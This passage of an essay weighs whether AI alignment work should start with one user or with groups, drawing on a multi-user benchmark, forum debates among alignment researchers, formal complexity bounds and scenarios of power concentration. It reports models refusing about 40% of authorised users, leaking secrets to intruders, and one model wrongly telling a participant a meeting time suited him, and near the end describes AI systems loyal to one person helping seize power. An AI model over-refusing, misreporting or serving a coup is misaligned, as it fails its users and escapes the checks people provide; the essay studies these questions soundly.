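| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
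| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

The top scores for choosing which instructions to follow are high, so the best current models can usually follow a ranking of users when the prompt states it. But this skill doesn't seem to improve steadily with general ability. OpenAI's successive models GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.5, 57.1, 74.4 and 96.9. GPT-5.2 did badly because it accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have accepted.

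Several models also refuse too much when they guard protected data. GPT-5.6 Sol gave away almost nothing, but it failed to serve about 40% of authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served 97.5% of them but scored only 77.3 for secrecy. Some leaks happen even when a model correctly refuses access. Claude 3.5 Haiku told an intruder the secret session ID while insisting that it could not give the intruder access to a vault.

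Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. GLM-5.3, the best model at it, failed one time in five. Yang and colleagues found that success fell as the group grew from 2 people to 20. In one case, a participant called Rupert said he had system maintenance on Wednesday and could come only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B booked the meeting for 10:30 and told him the time would work for him.

Nearly every model followed instructions less well when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the requests were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62. Models also became worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, a decline that a single-question test would mostly miss.

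Yang and colleagues also reran some of the tests with fewer people, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B. These reruns are more informative about the engineering reading than the main scores are.

- When users gave conflicting instructions, the researchers removed everyone except a user with the highest authority. Qwen3-30B improved from 60 to 71 and GPT-4o mini from 50 to 56. GPT-5.2 barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse, from 74 to 67.
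- With the protected data, every model served authorised users better when they were alone with it. But three of the four models kept secrets less well when an intruder was alone with them. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in company and leaked in 32% of the conversations with a lone intruder.
- For the meetings, the researchers let one organiser speak for everybody, with the same calendars and the same constraints. Success rose by between 15 and 32 points for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 66% to 90% in the cases where it had all the information from the start.

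A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played most of the people in these tests, including the users who wanted protected data and the participants who wanted meetings. When Yang and colleagues gave these parts to a weaker model, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute scores depend heavily on which model plays the users. Human raters reviewed 60 of the cases with the models' responses and found most of them plausible.

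The prompts also set the rules in advance, covering who outranks whom, who may see the data and who must attend the meeting, so the model only has to comply. Yang and colleagues leave disputes without such rules to future work. None of the tests therefore covers Ben, Chloe and Dev's disagreement about the budget, where nobody has told the assistant whose wishes should win. Every model also received all the users' messages inside a single user message, with names attached. Changing how the names appeared made little difference to the data-protection scores, but the researchers could not test the models with a separate label for each user.

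### Single-user assistants with other people around

Assistants built for one person end up involving others even when nobody plans it. In September 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues reviewed the research on this in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They found 4,086 records from 2022 onwards, read 237 papers in full and included 58 studies, ten of which they found by other means, such as following citations. They grouped the risks into five areas.

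Some of these risks affect people who never chose to use the assistant. Suppose Ana keeps a voice assistant in her kitchen, and a visiting friend says "just cancel it" about a film they had planned to watch. If the assistant treats every voice as Ana's, it may cancel her dentist appointment. An assistant can also show one user's stored data to another user of the same account, or draw sensitive conclusions about someone only mentioned in a message.

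The review is good evidence that such problems occur, but it cannot show how often. Chen and colleagues left out 65 papers that did not trace a clear risk to the involvement of other people. They also left out papers that only presented a method for adapting an assistant to groups without explaining such a risk. These exclusions suit a review of risks, but they made it less likely to include easy, successful adaptations. All the assistants in the review were built around one user, so it offers no comparison with assistants designed for groups from the start.

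### Two explanations for the same failures

A defender of the priority claim can read these results as a sign that the one-person problem is not yet solved. GPT-5.2 gave away a secret even without many users, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions no better with one user than with several. Models still do not reliably stay within the instructions of the people they work for. On this view, single-user models fail with teams because they also fail with individuals, and improving alignment with individuals would fix much of both problems.

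A critic can take the same results as a sign that the single-user design was wrong. The meetings are the best evidence for this. Success rose sharply when one organiser spoke for everyone, even though the constraints stayed the same. The extra failures came from having to keep track of several people who each spoke for themselves, and an assistant that only ever talks to Ana gets no practice at that. Some failures remained with one organiser, so each explanation probably accounts for part of the gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, having one organiser removed about 23 of the 34 failures in every 100 meetings, and 10 or so remained.

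Even this calculation has little bearing on the order of work, because it compares one speaker with several in the same finished model, which developers had trained mainly on conversations with one user. A model trained on teams from the start might have lost no meetings to the extra speakers, or it might have been worse at everything. We can't tell which from the scores or the review.

The order in which companies built their products doesn't settle the matter either. Companies sell most chatbots to people who use them alone, so they had a commercial reason to start with one user, whether or not that was technically easier. Some researchers have instead trained models for several users with different rights. Saha and colleagues, in *sudoLLM* (2025), trained a model to reveal sensitive information only to users who have a right to it, by hiding a signal of the user's identity in each question.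 The model still answers one user at a time.

### An experiment on the order of training

To test whether the order itself matters, researchers could take several copies of one language model, before it has had any training as an assistant, and train each on a different schedule. Comparing only two copies, one trained on individuals and then teams and the other on teams alone, would not answer the question. Every copy would get the same amount of computing and the same number of examples. The one-user examples would show an assistant helping a single person, and the team examples would show it serving several people who may disagree, with a record of who said what and who preferred which answer.

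| Copy | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| One, then many | One-user examples | Team examples |
| Many, then one | Team examples | One-user examples |
| Mixed | Both kinds, shuffled | Both kinds, shuffled |
| Many only | Team examples | Team examples |

The three copies trained on both kinds of example should get the same examples, so that any difference between them comes from the order. Comparing these copies with "many only" would show how much one-user examples help a team compared with more team examples.

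All the copies would then take the same tests. These could include the three Muses-Bench situations, with real people instead of simulated ones, and disputes between people of equal rank under a voting or veto rule. They should also include tests with a single user, to check whether training on teams also yields a good assistant for Ana.

If the weak version is right, "one, then many" will do better on the team tests than "mixed" or "many, then one". If it also beats "many only", one-user training is worth doing even for someone who cares only about teams. If it does worse than "many only", one-user training might still help a little, which the researchers could check by counting how many team examples each copy needs to reach the same score. If the strict version is right, "many only" will fail. The strict version will look false if the "many only" copy can settle a team's disputes about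 as well as the others.

The experiment could also separate the two explanations for why today's models fail with teams. Researchers would give more copies increasing amounts of one-user training before testing them on teams. If the models fail because one-person alignment is unfinished, team scores should keep rising along with one-user scores. If they fail because of their design, team scores should level off or fall while one-user scores keep improving. Repeating the runs with a separate label for each user, instead of one shared label, would show how much of the failure could be fixed by changing the chat format.

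Such an experiment need not take much computing. Training InstructGPT's largest model by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Companies now devote a larger share of their computing to this stage, so university researchers would have to work with small models, and the best order for a small model may not be best for a large one. Collecting the examples would be harder, because researchers would have to recruit groups of people who really disagree instead of paying one contractor for each comparison.

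Every copy would start from a language model whose first training includes many emails, forum threads and plays in which several people talk and disagree. The model therefore learns to predict conversations between many people before anybody trains it to help one. This may make "many only" look better than it would for a system that learned everything from scratch, though engineers building a team's assistant today would also begin with such a model.

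## The strategic reading: where research effort should go first

The strategic reading is advice, so facts about AI training alone can't settle it. Even if researchers had run the four training schedules and found that one-user training makes later team training easier, a lab would still have to decide how many people to put on each problem this year. That decision would depend on how much time the lab has, what other labs are doing and how much good it does to solve only alignment with one person. Anyone who advises starting with one person relies on estimates of these things, even if they haven't stated them.

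The advice "one person first" could be right for the field as a whole but wrong for the next person to join it. If 95 out of 100 researchers already work on alignment with one person, someone who thinks that problem is the more important might still send the next recruit to work on alignment with many.

### What the decision depends on

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, listed the relevant quantities in a comment on Critch's 2020 post. She distinguished "atomic" alignment, the ability to align one AI system with one user, from "social" alignment, the ability to align all AI systems taken together with society as a whole. Social alignment covers much more than one assistant shared by three colleagues, but her list works for either. It has four factors:

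- **Default pace.** How fast will each kind of alignment advance without special effort? If atomic alignment will arrive in time anyway, extra effort should go to social alignment.
- **Difficulty.** How much work does each kind need?
- **Dependence.** How far does progress on one kind require progress on the other?
- **The value of stopping halfway.** How bad would it be to achieve only atomic alignment?

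The first three factors are about research. The fourth depends on what people would do with powerful AI systems that serve only them, which is largely a political question.

Kosoy pointed out that difficulty and dependence can be combined into one function, which gives the cost of a little more progress on one problem given the progress so far on both. Suppose making a team's assistant slightly more reliable costs $1 million today but would cost $200,000 once one-person assistants work well. Where to spend first then depends on how soon one-person assistants will work well. On the strict engineering reading, the cost of improving the team's assistant is infinite until researchers reach some milestone with one person.

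She also mentioned the argument that nobody should work on alignment at all until AI systems are more capable. It has the same form as the advice to delay work on alignment with many principals, but many people who give that advice would reject this argument. So they need figures for their own case as well. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus, and she asked for more detailed arguments about each factor.

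### How much is left after the first step

The exchange under Miller's post was about difficulty and dependence. The reader who suggested starting with one person, who writes under the name harfe, separated three tasks:

- **A:** align a highly capable AI system with one person.
- **B:** align such a system with a group.
- **C:** do B after completing A.

Harfe thinks that all three are hard, that B is the hardest, and that A is much harder than C. Miller accepted everything except the last point. He suspects that C is harder than A, and he doubts that C is much easier than B. If he is right, finishing A would save little of the work on groups.

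Harfe concluded that researchers should focus on A first and put more resources into it, because it is harder. Putting more resources into the harder problem is sensible for someone who means to solve both, but difficulty alone doesn't determine which to work on first. A student with an easy exam on Monday and a hard one on Friday revises for the easy one first because it comes sooner.

Miller gave two reasons for his own ranking. The first is that product recommendation engines already learn individual people's preferences pretty well. This is weak evidence, because much of the difficulty of A comes from giving a capable system the power to act, and a shop's website that guesses which kettle Ana would like can't send out her documents or delete her files.

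His second reason comes from game theory. He wrote that no single agent can represent and carry out the collective interests of a group whose interests conflict, apart from special cases such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Taken literally, this would make B and C impossible, and the question of which task to do first would be pointless. But one mediator can find a settlement that both members of a divorcing couple prefer to a trial, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. Miller's point does hold in a weaker form, in that some members of a group will usually get less than they wanted and may dispute the rule that decided it. Such disputes can take longer to settle than any engineering problem, although alignment researchers may not be the people who settle them.

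Other people expect C to be almost no work. In a forum thread called *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, one participant asked why so many alignment researchers believe this. Someone replied, citing Harsanyi, that under some assumptions about rationality there is a single correct way to combine people's preferences, so engineers could align a system with each person in turn and then apply his result.

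Harsanyi's result leaves much of the work to be done because it doesn't set the weights. In the earlier welfare example, the team's gains and losses from sending the full budget total 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 with equal weights, so the assistant sends it. If Chloe's welfare counts double, the total is 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, and the assistant holds it. Both totals are weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi described. Someone still has to choose the weights and find out how much each person gains or loses on a common scale.

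Kosoy gave more practical reasons to expect a large C. She imagined engineers who can build AI systems for single users and try to use them to serve a whole population. If there are only a few systems, anyone who hijacks the channel through which people instruct them gains enormous power. Somebody also has to work out by hand how to combine people's wishes into instructions, and a powerful system may amplify any mistake in the method. If there is a system for every person, each has to be robust enough for untrained people to use correctly, and the cost may be prohibitive. The systems also have to cooperate with each other.

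Christiano thought it fairly unlikely that society would reach a good outcome through an AI system that combines everybody's wishes. He expected people to rely on existing institutions instead. Firms and governments could use one-person techniques to get AI systems that serve them as organisations, and systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. On this view C is small because people already did much of that work when they created companies and elections.

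Christiano's route would help Ben, Chloe and Dev if their firm had a procedure for deciding whether the budget goes out, since the assistant could follow the outcome. They have none, and neither do many households, platoons and groups of friends. So C is probably smaller for a government, which has such procedures, than for a family, even though a government involves more people.

A more radical way to shrink C would be to hand it to the AI system that comes out of A. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch described this plan, in which people would invent a superintelligent machine, align it with themselves, and then ask it how society should be structured. He called the approach "mathematically valid" but did not expect events to go that way. As powerful institutions came close to having such a machine,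 political tensions would rise, and each institution would race to make the machine serve its own values. In his post he added that leaving questions of social choice to future AI systems would make people less able to check the answers. This second objection is stronger because, even if the politics went smoothly, a committee that had never studied voting rules would be in a poor position to judge a machine's proposal for one.

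### Two routes and ten years

Suppose one research group has ten years before AI systems become powerful enough that groups of people will depend on them. The figures below are invented, but the first row fits harfe's ranking of the tasks and the second fits Miller's.

| | A: one person | C: the group, after A | A then C | B: the group directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harfe's ranking | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years |
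| Miller's ranking | 3 years | 8 years | 11 years | 9 years |

In the first row, starting with one person gets the group an aligned system with a year to spare, while the direct route finishes two years late. In the second row, only the direct route finishes in time. Harfe and Miller agree in both rows that B is harder than either A or C, so their agreement doesn't help the research group choose a route.

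The choice depends on how much of the work on groups A saves. In the first row, A takes 6 years and saves 9, cutting the work on groups from 12 years to 3. In the second row, A takes 3 years and saves 1. The deadline matters too. With only eight years, the researchers could not finish the work on groups by either route in either row, and the most they could finish is A.

The researchers may not know which row applies. If they think the two are equally likely, each route gives them an even chance of finishing on time. Starting with A and changing course doesn't help, because in the second row they finish A in year 3 and then need 8 more years for C, or 9 for B. They would learn which row applies too late to switch.

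But suppose that a one-year pilot study, serving a few small groups, would show which row is correct. If they spend the first year on it, they have nine years left, exactly enough for the better route in either row. Their chance of success rises from a half to certainty. Real pilot studies are less conclusive, but the example shows why even someone who leans towards harfe's ranking should want some early research on groups.

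### Dependence without waiting

In those examples, one group of researchers does one thing at a time. With more people, the work can overlap. Suppose other labs will finish A in year 6, and C takes 5 years of work, 3 of which don't depend on A.

A team that waits for A starts in year 6 and finishes C in year 11, a year late. A team that does the independent part beforehand has only 2 years' work left in year 6, and finishes in year 8. It can start the independent part as late as the end of year 3 and still finish on that schedule. C does depend on A in this example, because nobody can finish it before A is done, but it doesn't follow that nobody should start it before then.

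Nisan, another commenter on Critch's post, gave a good example of real dependence. Once engineers can build an agent that does what a person wants, they could build one that helps two people draw up a mutually beneficial contract within a policy that a third person wrote. Nisan thought that slipshod alignment might not be good enough for this. An agent that misreads one person's instructions would also misread the policy. But researchers don't need such an agent to study how the two people should share an unforeseen gain that the contract doesn't cover, or what they should be able to inspect before they trust the agent with both sides' secrets.

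Early work can also go to waste, because nobody knows in advance what the solution to A will look like. If two of the three years of early work turned out to be useless, the team would redo those two years after year 6 and finish in year 10, still on time. If all three were useless, the team would finish in year 11, just as if it had waited.

The more serious drawback of starting C early is that the same people could have worked on A. If they join the other labs until A is done and only then start C, they finish C five years after A. That is sooner than with the early start only if their help moves A's completion from year 6 to before year 3. Adding people rarely halves the length of a well-staffed project, but it might in a field where only a handful of people worked on A.

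Critch defended early work with a comparison from his own career. In 2011 a presentation by Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, led him to believe that deep learning would take off and need a lot of alignment research, which many AI researchers then considered premature. By 2020 he similarly expected alignment with one person to take off and create a need for work on what he called "AI civility", which many alignment researchers regarded as too early. The comparison shows that experts can be wrong to call a subject premature. It would be stronger if it identified which early work from 2011 turned out to be useful, since that work corresponds to the part of C that can go ahead before A.

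### Formal limits on aligning with many values

Some recent papers try to measure the difficulty of alignment mathematically. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, treats alignment as reaching agreement by exchanging messages. With high probability, N participants, both people and AI systems, must agree to within a small margin ε on each of M objectives, such as "how good is this plan for the client?". They may start with different beliefs, but they reason perfectly and can compute without limit.

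Nayebi proves that even these ideal participants must, in the worst case, exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε).

For Ana and her assistant, N is 2. For the assistant and three colleagues, N is 4, so N² goes from 4 to 16 and the minimum is four times as large. If the colleagues each have to agree with the assistant but not with each other, the minimum grows with N instead of N², so it doubles.

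The number of objectives can matter more than the number of people. If Ana's assistant must agree with her about 20 things, M × N² is 20 × 4 = 80. If the team's assistant must agree with the team about only one, such as whether a plan is within budget, M × N² is 1 × 16 = 16. By this measure, one person with 20 concerns is five times as demanding as three people with one. Nayebi regards the number of values as a more fundamental obstacle than the number of participants, so his result gives little support for ranking problems by the number of principals.

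A second, more pessimistic result covers participants that, like real AI systems, have limited computing power and learn about the world by sampling it. In the worst case, the resources they need grow at least as fast as M × N × eᴰ, where D is the number of situations that the objectives distinguish. With 10 situations, eᴰ is about 22,000, and with 20 it is about 485 million. Going from Ana to the team doubles N and so doubles this bound, while adding a single situation multiplies it by about 2.7. The worst cases involve rare events that matter, and a system needs a great many samples to learn about them. This difficulty is almost as great with Ana alone as with the team.

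These are lower bounds for worst cases, and ordinary cases may be far easier. The first bound also counts all the information that the participants need to exchange, no matter how little it costs to get. A language model has already learned from trillions of words in which people explain what they like and object to. If most human values can be inferred from those words, the bound is less alarming, because developers could still need to pay for only a small number of ratings.

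*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training on human ratings. It derives a resource requirement containing the term 2ᵈ, where d measures how many aspects of the context people's judgments depend on, and concludes that bigger models and more data can't overcome this without new ideas. Halving d from 60 to 30 would shrink that term by a factor of about a billion. The paper therefore urges funding agencies to favor research that reduces such exponents over small improvements to present methods.

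It also suggests ways around the barrier. If a population falls into clusters with similar values, developers could question people only where the model is uncertain, and the number of samples they need might grow with the square root of the population. For 10,000 people, that would be on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000. Developers could also combine separate modules for regional cultures with one safety module for everyone. Both ideas concern groups from the outset, and researchers could test them with today's models.

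The bounds do count against one version of C. If it means representing all the values of billions of people exactly, no plausible amount of time is enough, and finishing A first would not change that. Nayebi advises choosing a small set of values for each use, or a target that nearly everyone can accept. In a companion paper he proposes *corrigibility*, which roughly means that people can always correct the system or switch it off. He ranks safety objectives strictly above the task, so that no gain on the task can justify a breach. That would serve Ana well, but for the team it again raises the question of who may switch the system off.

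### Will companies solve the one-person problem anyway?

Critch rests most of his case on default pace. He expects companies to solve most of the one-person problem because they can sell the result. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that most of the world economy consists of selling to individual customers and companies, so making an AI system do what a customer wants is "so profitable" that nobody will neglect it. He even counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, as an alignment problem.

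Critch expects problems to be neglected when they are hard and no one profits from solving them. His example is a patient who is billed for seeing a neurologist and learns that the insurer never authorised the visit. The office that made the appointment, the doctor, the insurer and the patient could each have prevented this, and none of them wanted it, but preventing it was nobody's job in particular. Critch thinks that AI is most likely to destroy humanity through failures of this kind between companies, industries or countries.

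His post puts numbers on these judgments, which he calls "entirely subjective". He gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much contributions to it would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. By neglect he meant too little technical progress, not too little publicity. Seven of the areas are enough to show the pattern.

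| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | One person, one system | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | No people, one system | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding side effects | One person, one system | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Making systems' reasoning understandable | One person, one system | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
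| Fairness | Several people, one system | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Several people, one system | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Several people, several systems | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch scores the areas that involve several people fairly high, but he also gives an 8 to research on understanding a single system, more than he gives social choice. He thinks research on understanding a single system is also one of the safest areas for a young researcher to enter. The table therefore supports avoiding work that companies will pay for anyway, such as learning what their customers like, but not a rule that people should prefer research on many principals.

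Six years later, companies still haven't solved the one-person problem, as GPT-5.2's leaks to a lone intruder in Muses-Bench suggest.

Such leaks don't refute his scores, because his forecast runs to 2030 and a model can predict its user's preferences very well and still be fooled by a stranger. But they expose a gap in the argument that others will do the work, since many people can work on a problem without solving it in time. If companies on their own would finish A in year 6, an outside researcher should probably start on C. If they would finish it in year 12 and only ten years are available, outside help with A might be the only way to get either A or C.

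Nisan doubted that companies' incentives would be enough, and would have accepted Critch's claim only if alignment were easy. A product might pass a company's internal review and cause no immediate lawsuits, yet not be aligned enough to avoid disaster. Nisan concluded that both problems need special effort because "the free market might not give it to us".

### Does better alignment only bring release forward?

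Critch also claimed, more controversially, that contributions to one-person alignment are generally unhelpful for preventing extinction even if they succeed. He reasoned that companies release powerful systems as soon as they are reliable enough, so alignment research leads to earlier releases and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about how people may use AI.

Christiano replied that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company scores an assistant's reliability and speed out of 100 each and releases it when the scores total 150. Before an advance in alignment, it releases an assistant that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. Afterwards it can release one that scores 90 and 60. The public gets a slower but more reliable system, so the research has done good.

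Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that it may as well be the only factor. If he is right, the company releases its assistant when reliability reaches 90, and research moves the release from 2030 to 2028 without making the assistant any more reliable at release.

Critch's view depends on the required level of reliability staying fixed. If customers and regulators raise their standards as better systems appear, research will make released systems more reliable, as Christiano thinks. Researchers could test this by comparing how reliable successive models were at release and how long companies held them back. If reliability at release hardly rose while the gaps between releases shrank, that would support Critch's view.

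Christiano also argued directly for working on one-person alignment. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. If developers can control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will behave that way. The argument doesn't depend on any plan for governing society. Critch did not deny that one-person alignment helps, but he placed more of the risk elsewhere. He replied that "turning up the volume" on what each individual can do doesn't by itself make society healthier and may hasten its destruction.

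The two also disagreed about who should do the other work. Christiano called improving laws and institutions one of the most important things anyone can do, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. Kosoy's list leaves out how well a researcher is suited to the work. Someone who is good at training models and bad at drafting laws may do more good on A even if C needs more people.

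Sammy Martin replied that nobody could know in advance whether AI requires the same improvements as good government generally. Experiments with AI agents might, for example, reveal a damaging way of coordinating that one specific regulation would prevent. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out. He added that he did not favour relying entirely on one-person alignment, and only wanted to understand why Critch rated the alternative so much higher even before considering how neglected each area was.

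Some research is hard to put on either side. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that the important thing is learning to train a system towards any desired behaviour. Governments will often ask for systems with some loosely worded property, such as fairness. Researchers can work out which behaviours have that property, train the system to produce them, and use work on robustness to make sure it keeps doing so. He expected this to be enough, within a decade, to stop language systems in nearly all cases from deceiving people into thinking they are human. Such research aims at a target that no single user chose, although Critch classifies much of it as alignment between one person and one system.

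Christiano thought unusual estimates of the size of the various risks led to most of the views in Critch's post that other researchers would reject. He said an argument about the relative size of those risks would be the most likely to change his mind. So two experts who largely agree on how the problems fit together gave opposite advice because they estimated the risks differently.

### Counting papers

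Nobody publishes a count of how many researchers work on aligning AI with one principal and how many work on aligning it with several. The nearest substitute is an annual survey, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its reviewers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server and a year of forum posts, and sorted about 800 links into research areas. They warn that they are specialists in almost none of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

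The *Multi-agent first* group of areas contains 62 papers. Nine are under "Aligned to who?", which covers technical ways to account for the variety of human values, cultures and communities. Eight concern rules that an ideal civic deliberation might produce, and 24 concern interactions between several AI systems. For comparison, the same review lists 34 papers on testing what models are capable of, 22 on getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert safety measures, and 18 on removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model.

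These counts are only rough evidence of neglect. A survey paper and a major experiment count the same, and work that companies keep private isn't counted. The larger areas also include research that isn't about serving one person, such as tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. But the figures fit Critch's forecast that group decisions would still get too little attention.

Nobody has measured whether C would be easy once A is done, and finishing A is a slow way to find out. Nine papers might be a reasonable number if we were certain C would be easy. Since we aren't, more of the field's effort should go to trying parts of C now, with the imperfect assistants that already exist, even if harfe's ranking is right.

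## What happens if AI can serve one person but not many

The last factor on Kosoy's list was how good the world would be if progress stopped at AI systems that each serve one person, with none that serve society as a whole. If that world would be nearly as good as the one people hope for, work on aligning AI with groups can wait. If it would be terrible, hurrying towards it may be a mistake even if the research goes well.

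In an office, AI that can serve one person but not many does little harm. Ana has an assistant she can rely on, and Ben, Chloe and Dev go on arguing about the budget as before. But Kosoy had in mind AI powerful enough to transform society, whose owners might not need anyone else's cooperation.

### Three outcomes and a formula

Kosoy described three ways in which the arrival of such AI could turn out.

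- **It serves nobody.** AI becomes powerful before anyone can align it with even one user, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
- **It serves a few.** Developers can align a system with its user but not all the systems together with society. A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or rival factions go to war.
- **It serves everyone.** Both kinds of alignment keep up, and the benefits reach the whole of society.

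She added that the outcomes probably fall along a spectrum. Still, three outcomes are enough to show how the value of the middle one affects research priorities.

*v* is the value of AI that serves a few people, on an arbitrary scale where AI that serves nobody is 0 and AI that serves everyone is 1. If *v* is 0.8, the world gets most of the benefit of AI that serves everyone. If *v* is 0.1, the world is hardly better off than with AI that serves nobody, and if *v* is negative, it is worse off. Kosoy thought it arguable that serving a few is better than serving nobody, but she allowed that it might not be.

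Let *p* be the chance that developers learn to align powerful AI with one person, and *q* the chance that, having done so, they go on to align it with everyone. AI then serves everyone with probability pq and a few with probability p(1 − q). The expected value is

pq × 1 + p(1 − q) × v = p(q + (1 − q)v).

A small rise in p increases this total by [q + (1 − q)v] times the size of the rise, where the expression in brackets is the average value of the world after alignment with one person has succeeded. A small rise in q increases it by p(1 − v) times the size of the rise, because it helps only if alignment with one person succeeds, and then it replaces a world worth v with a world worth 1.

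| p | q | v | Gain from raising p | Gain from raising q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

In the first row, an extra percentage point on p is worth nine times as much as one on q, so researchers should work on the one-person problem. In the second row, one-person alignment will probably succeed anyway and a world that stops there is poor, so a point on q is worth more than twice as much as one on p. In the third row, progress on the one-person problem does harm because it raises the chance of a world worse than disaster. With q at 0.3, such progress is harmful whenever v is below about −0.43.

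The two gains are equal when v = (p − q)/(1 + p − q). If p and q are the same, v is 0, so anyone who thinks that both kinds of alignment are equally likely to succeed, and that serving a few is at all better than serving nobody, should prefer to raise p. With the chances in the second row, raising p is better only if v exceeds 0.375.

This assumes that a point on p costs as much as a point on q, which depends on the difficulty, dependence and default pace of the research. If a point on q cost three times as much in the second row, the same money would produce a gain of 0.27 if spent on q and 0.37 if spent on p, and the advice would reverse. The formula also leaves out any direct route to AI that serves everyone. And it treats p, q and v as independent, so that progress with one person changes neither the chance of the next step nor the value of the world in between, which is inconsistent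 with most of the arguments about v.

### Whether control would spread

Critch and Krueger think that if AI could serve one person but not many, the world would not stay that way for long. As part of what they call the *multiplicity thesis*, they expect that outsiders will soon want a share in a powerful system and that its makers will have reasons to sell copies. They say control could also spread because the system's creators may disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed what they would do next. They also expect rival research groups to see what the system can do and try to build their own.

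If control spreads, v might be higher, because more people would share power and nobody would hold it absolutely. But it might be lower, because many powerful systems with different owners would be interacting before anyone had learned how to manage them. The thesis is also only about incentives, and outsiders who want a share of a system may face an owner strong enough to refuse them.

Suppose a lab makes a breakthrough in aligning AI with one person and sells systems to a bank, a government and an airline, each aligned with its buyer. Critch and Krueger point out that many people and many systems would immediately be interacting, although the engineers had designed for one of each. They therefore distinguish the research, which raises q by helping with harder cases, from releasing the products too early, which lowers v. Society usually learns from premature releases, but it could not learn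 from one that caused human extinction.

In principle, a lab could get the benefit without the damage by sharing its results with researchers some years before selling the product. That would be expensive, and if Critch is right that companies release systems as soon as they are reliable enough, it will rarely happen. He and Krueger list other possible side effects of success with one person. Competing developers may take more risks once they trust their systems to obey them. People may also rely on precautions that stop working. For example, a country can switch off a faulty chatbot, but perhaps not a faulty system that distributes its food.

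How bad this would be depends on how well people can coordinate without new technical help. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which existing institutions would manage. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Engineers developed the internet's basic rules through a community with no formal hierarchy.

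On the pessimistic view, the systems would act too fast. On 6 May 2010, interactions between competing firms' trading programs sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Critch and Krueger also ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science might advance much faster, but pollution might also grow much faster, and some of the fast thinkers might try to seize power before anyone else could react.

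Neither set of examples settles the matter. The ozone treaty covered a few kinds of chemical made by a fairly small number of companies, and 14 years may be more time than AI allows. Share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, so the crash is better evidence that automated systems can surprise their owners than that the effects will last. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view is right. They think it wise, even without a forecast, to work out in technical detail what many people and many systems will need, and to do so before the world becomes unstable.

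### Why firms and governments might not pass it on

Christiano expected existing institutions to use one-person techniques, and he was not convinced that alignment with one user would leave power with a few. He asked what plausible approach to aligning AI with one user "couldn't be used by a firm or government" to represent shareholders or citizens. If a company already acts for its shareholders, an AI system that follows the company's instructions would act for them too.

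He considered some possible answers and had a question about each. One group might pull ahead and take power, but he asked why that group would use techniques for serving everybody else, even if researchers had developed them. AI might make organisations worse at representing their members, but he wanted to know how. Or governments might already represent their citizens badly and AI might make existing inequality worse, but he asked how research on serving many people would prevent that.

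Kosoy replied that the answer depends on how much power extra spending on AI buys. If the biggest project gets a system far stronger than all the others, whoever controls that system has all the power, so it must either be democratic by design or have very secure rules on who can use it. If power grows only in proportion to spending, an owner who can afford a thousand systems has about a thousand times the power of someone with one. She expected firms and governments to use their capital this way until everyone else became irrelevant, and thought only regulation could stop them. In a case between these two, there would be many powerful systems, though far fewer than people. Society could then do without AI that serves many users at once, as long as the systems were good at cooperating.

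Her reply shows how the few could get ahead, but Christiano had also asked why organisations would stop representing their members. A possible mechanism comes from *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It notes that even dictators now rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to keep power. Suppose a minister wants officials to throw away some of the opposition's ballots. She needs many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. If AI systems loyal to her alone did the officials' work, she would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

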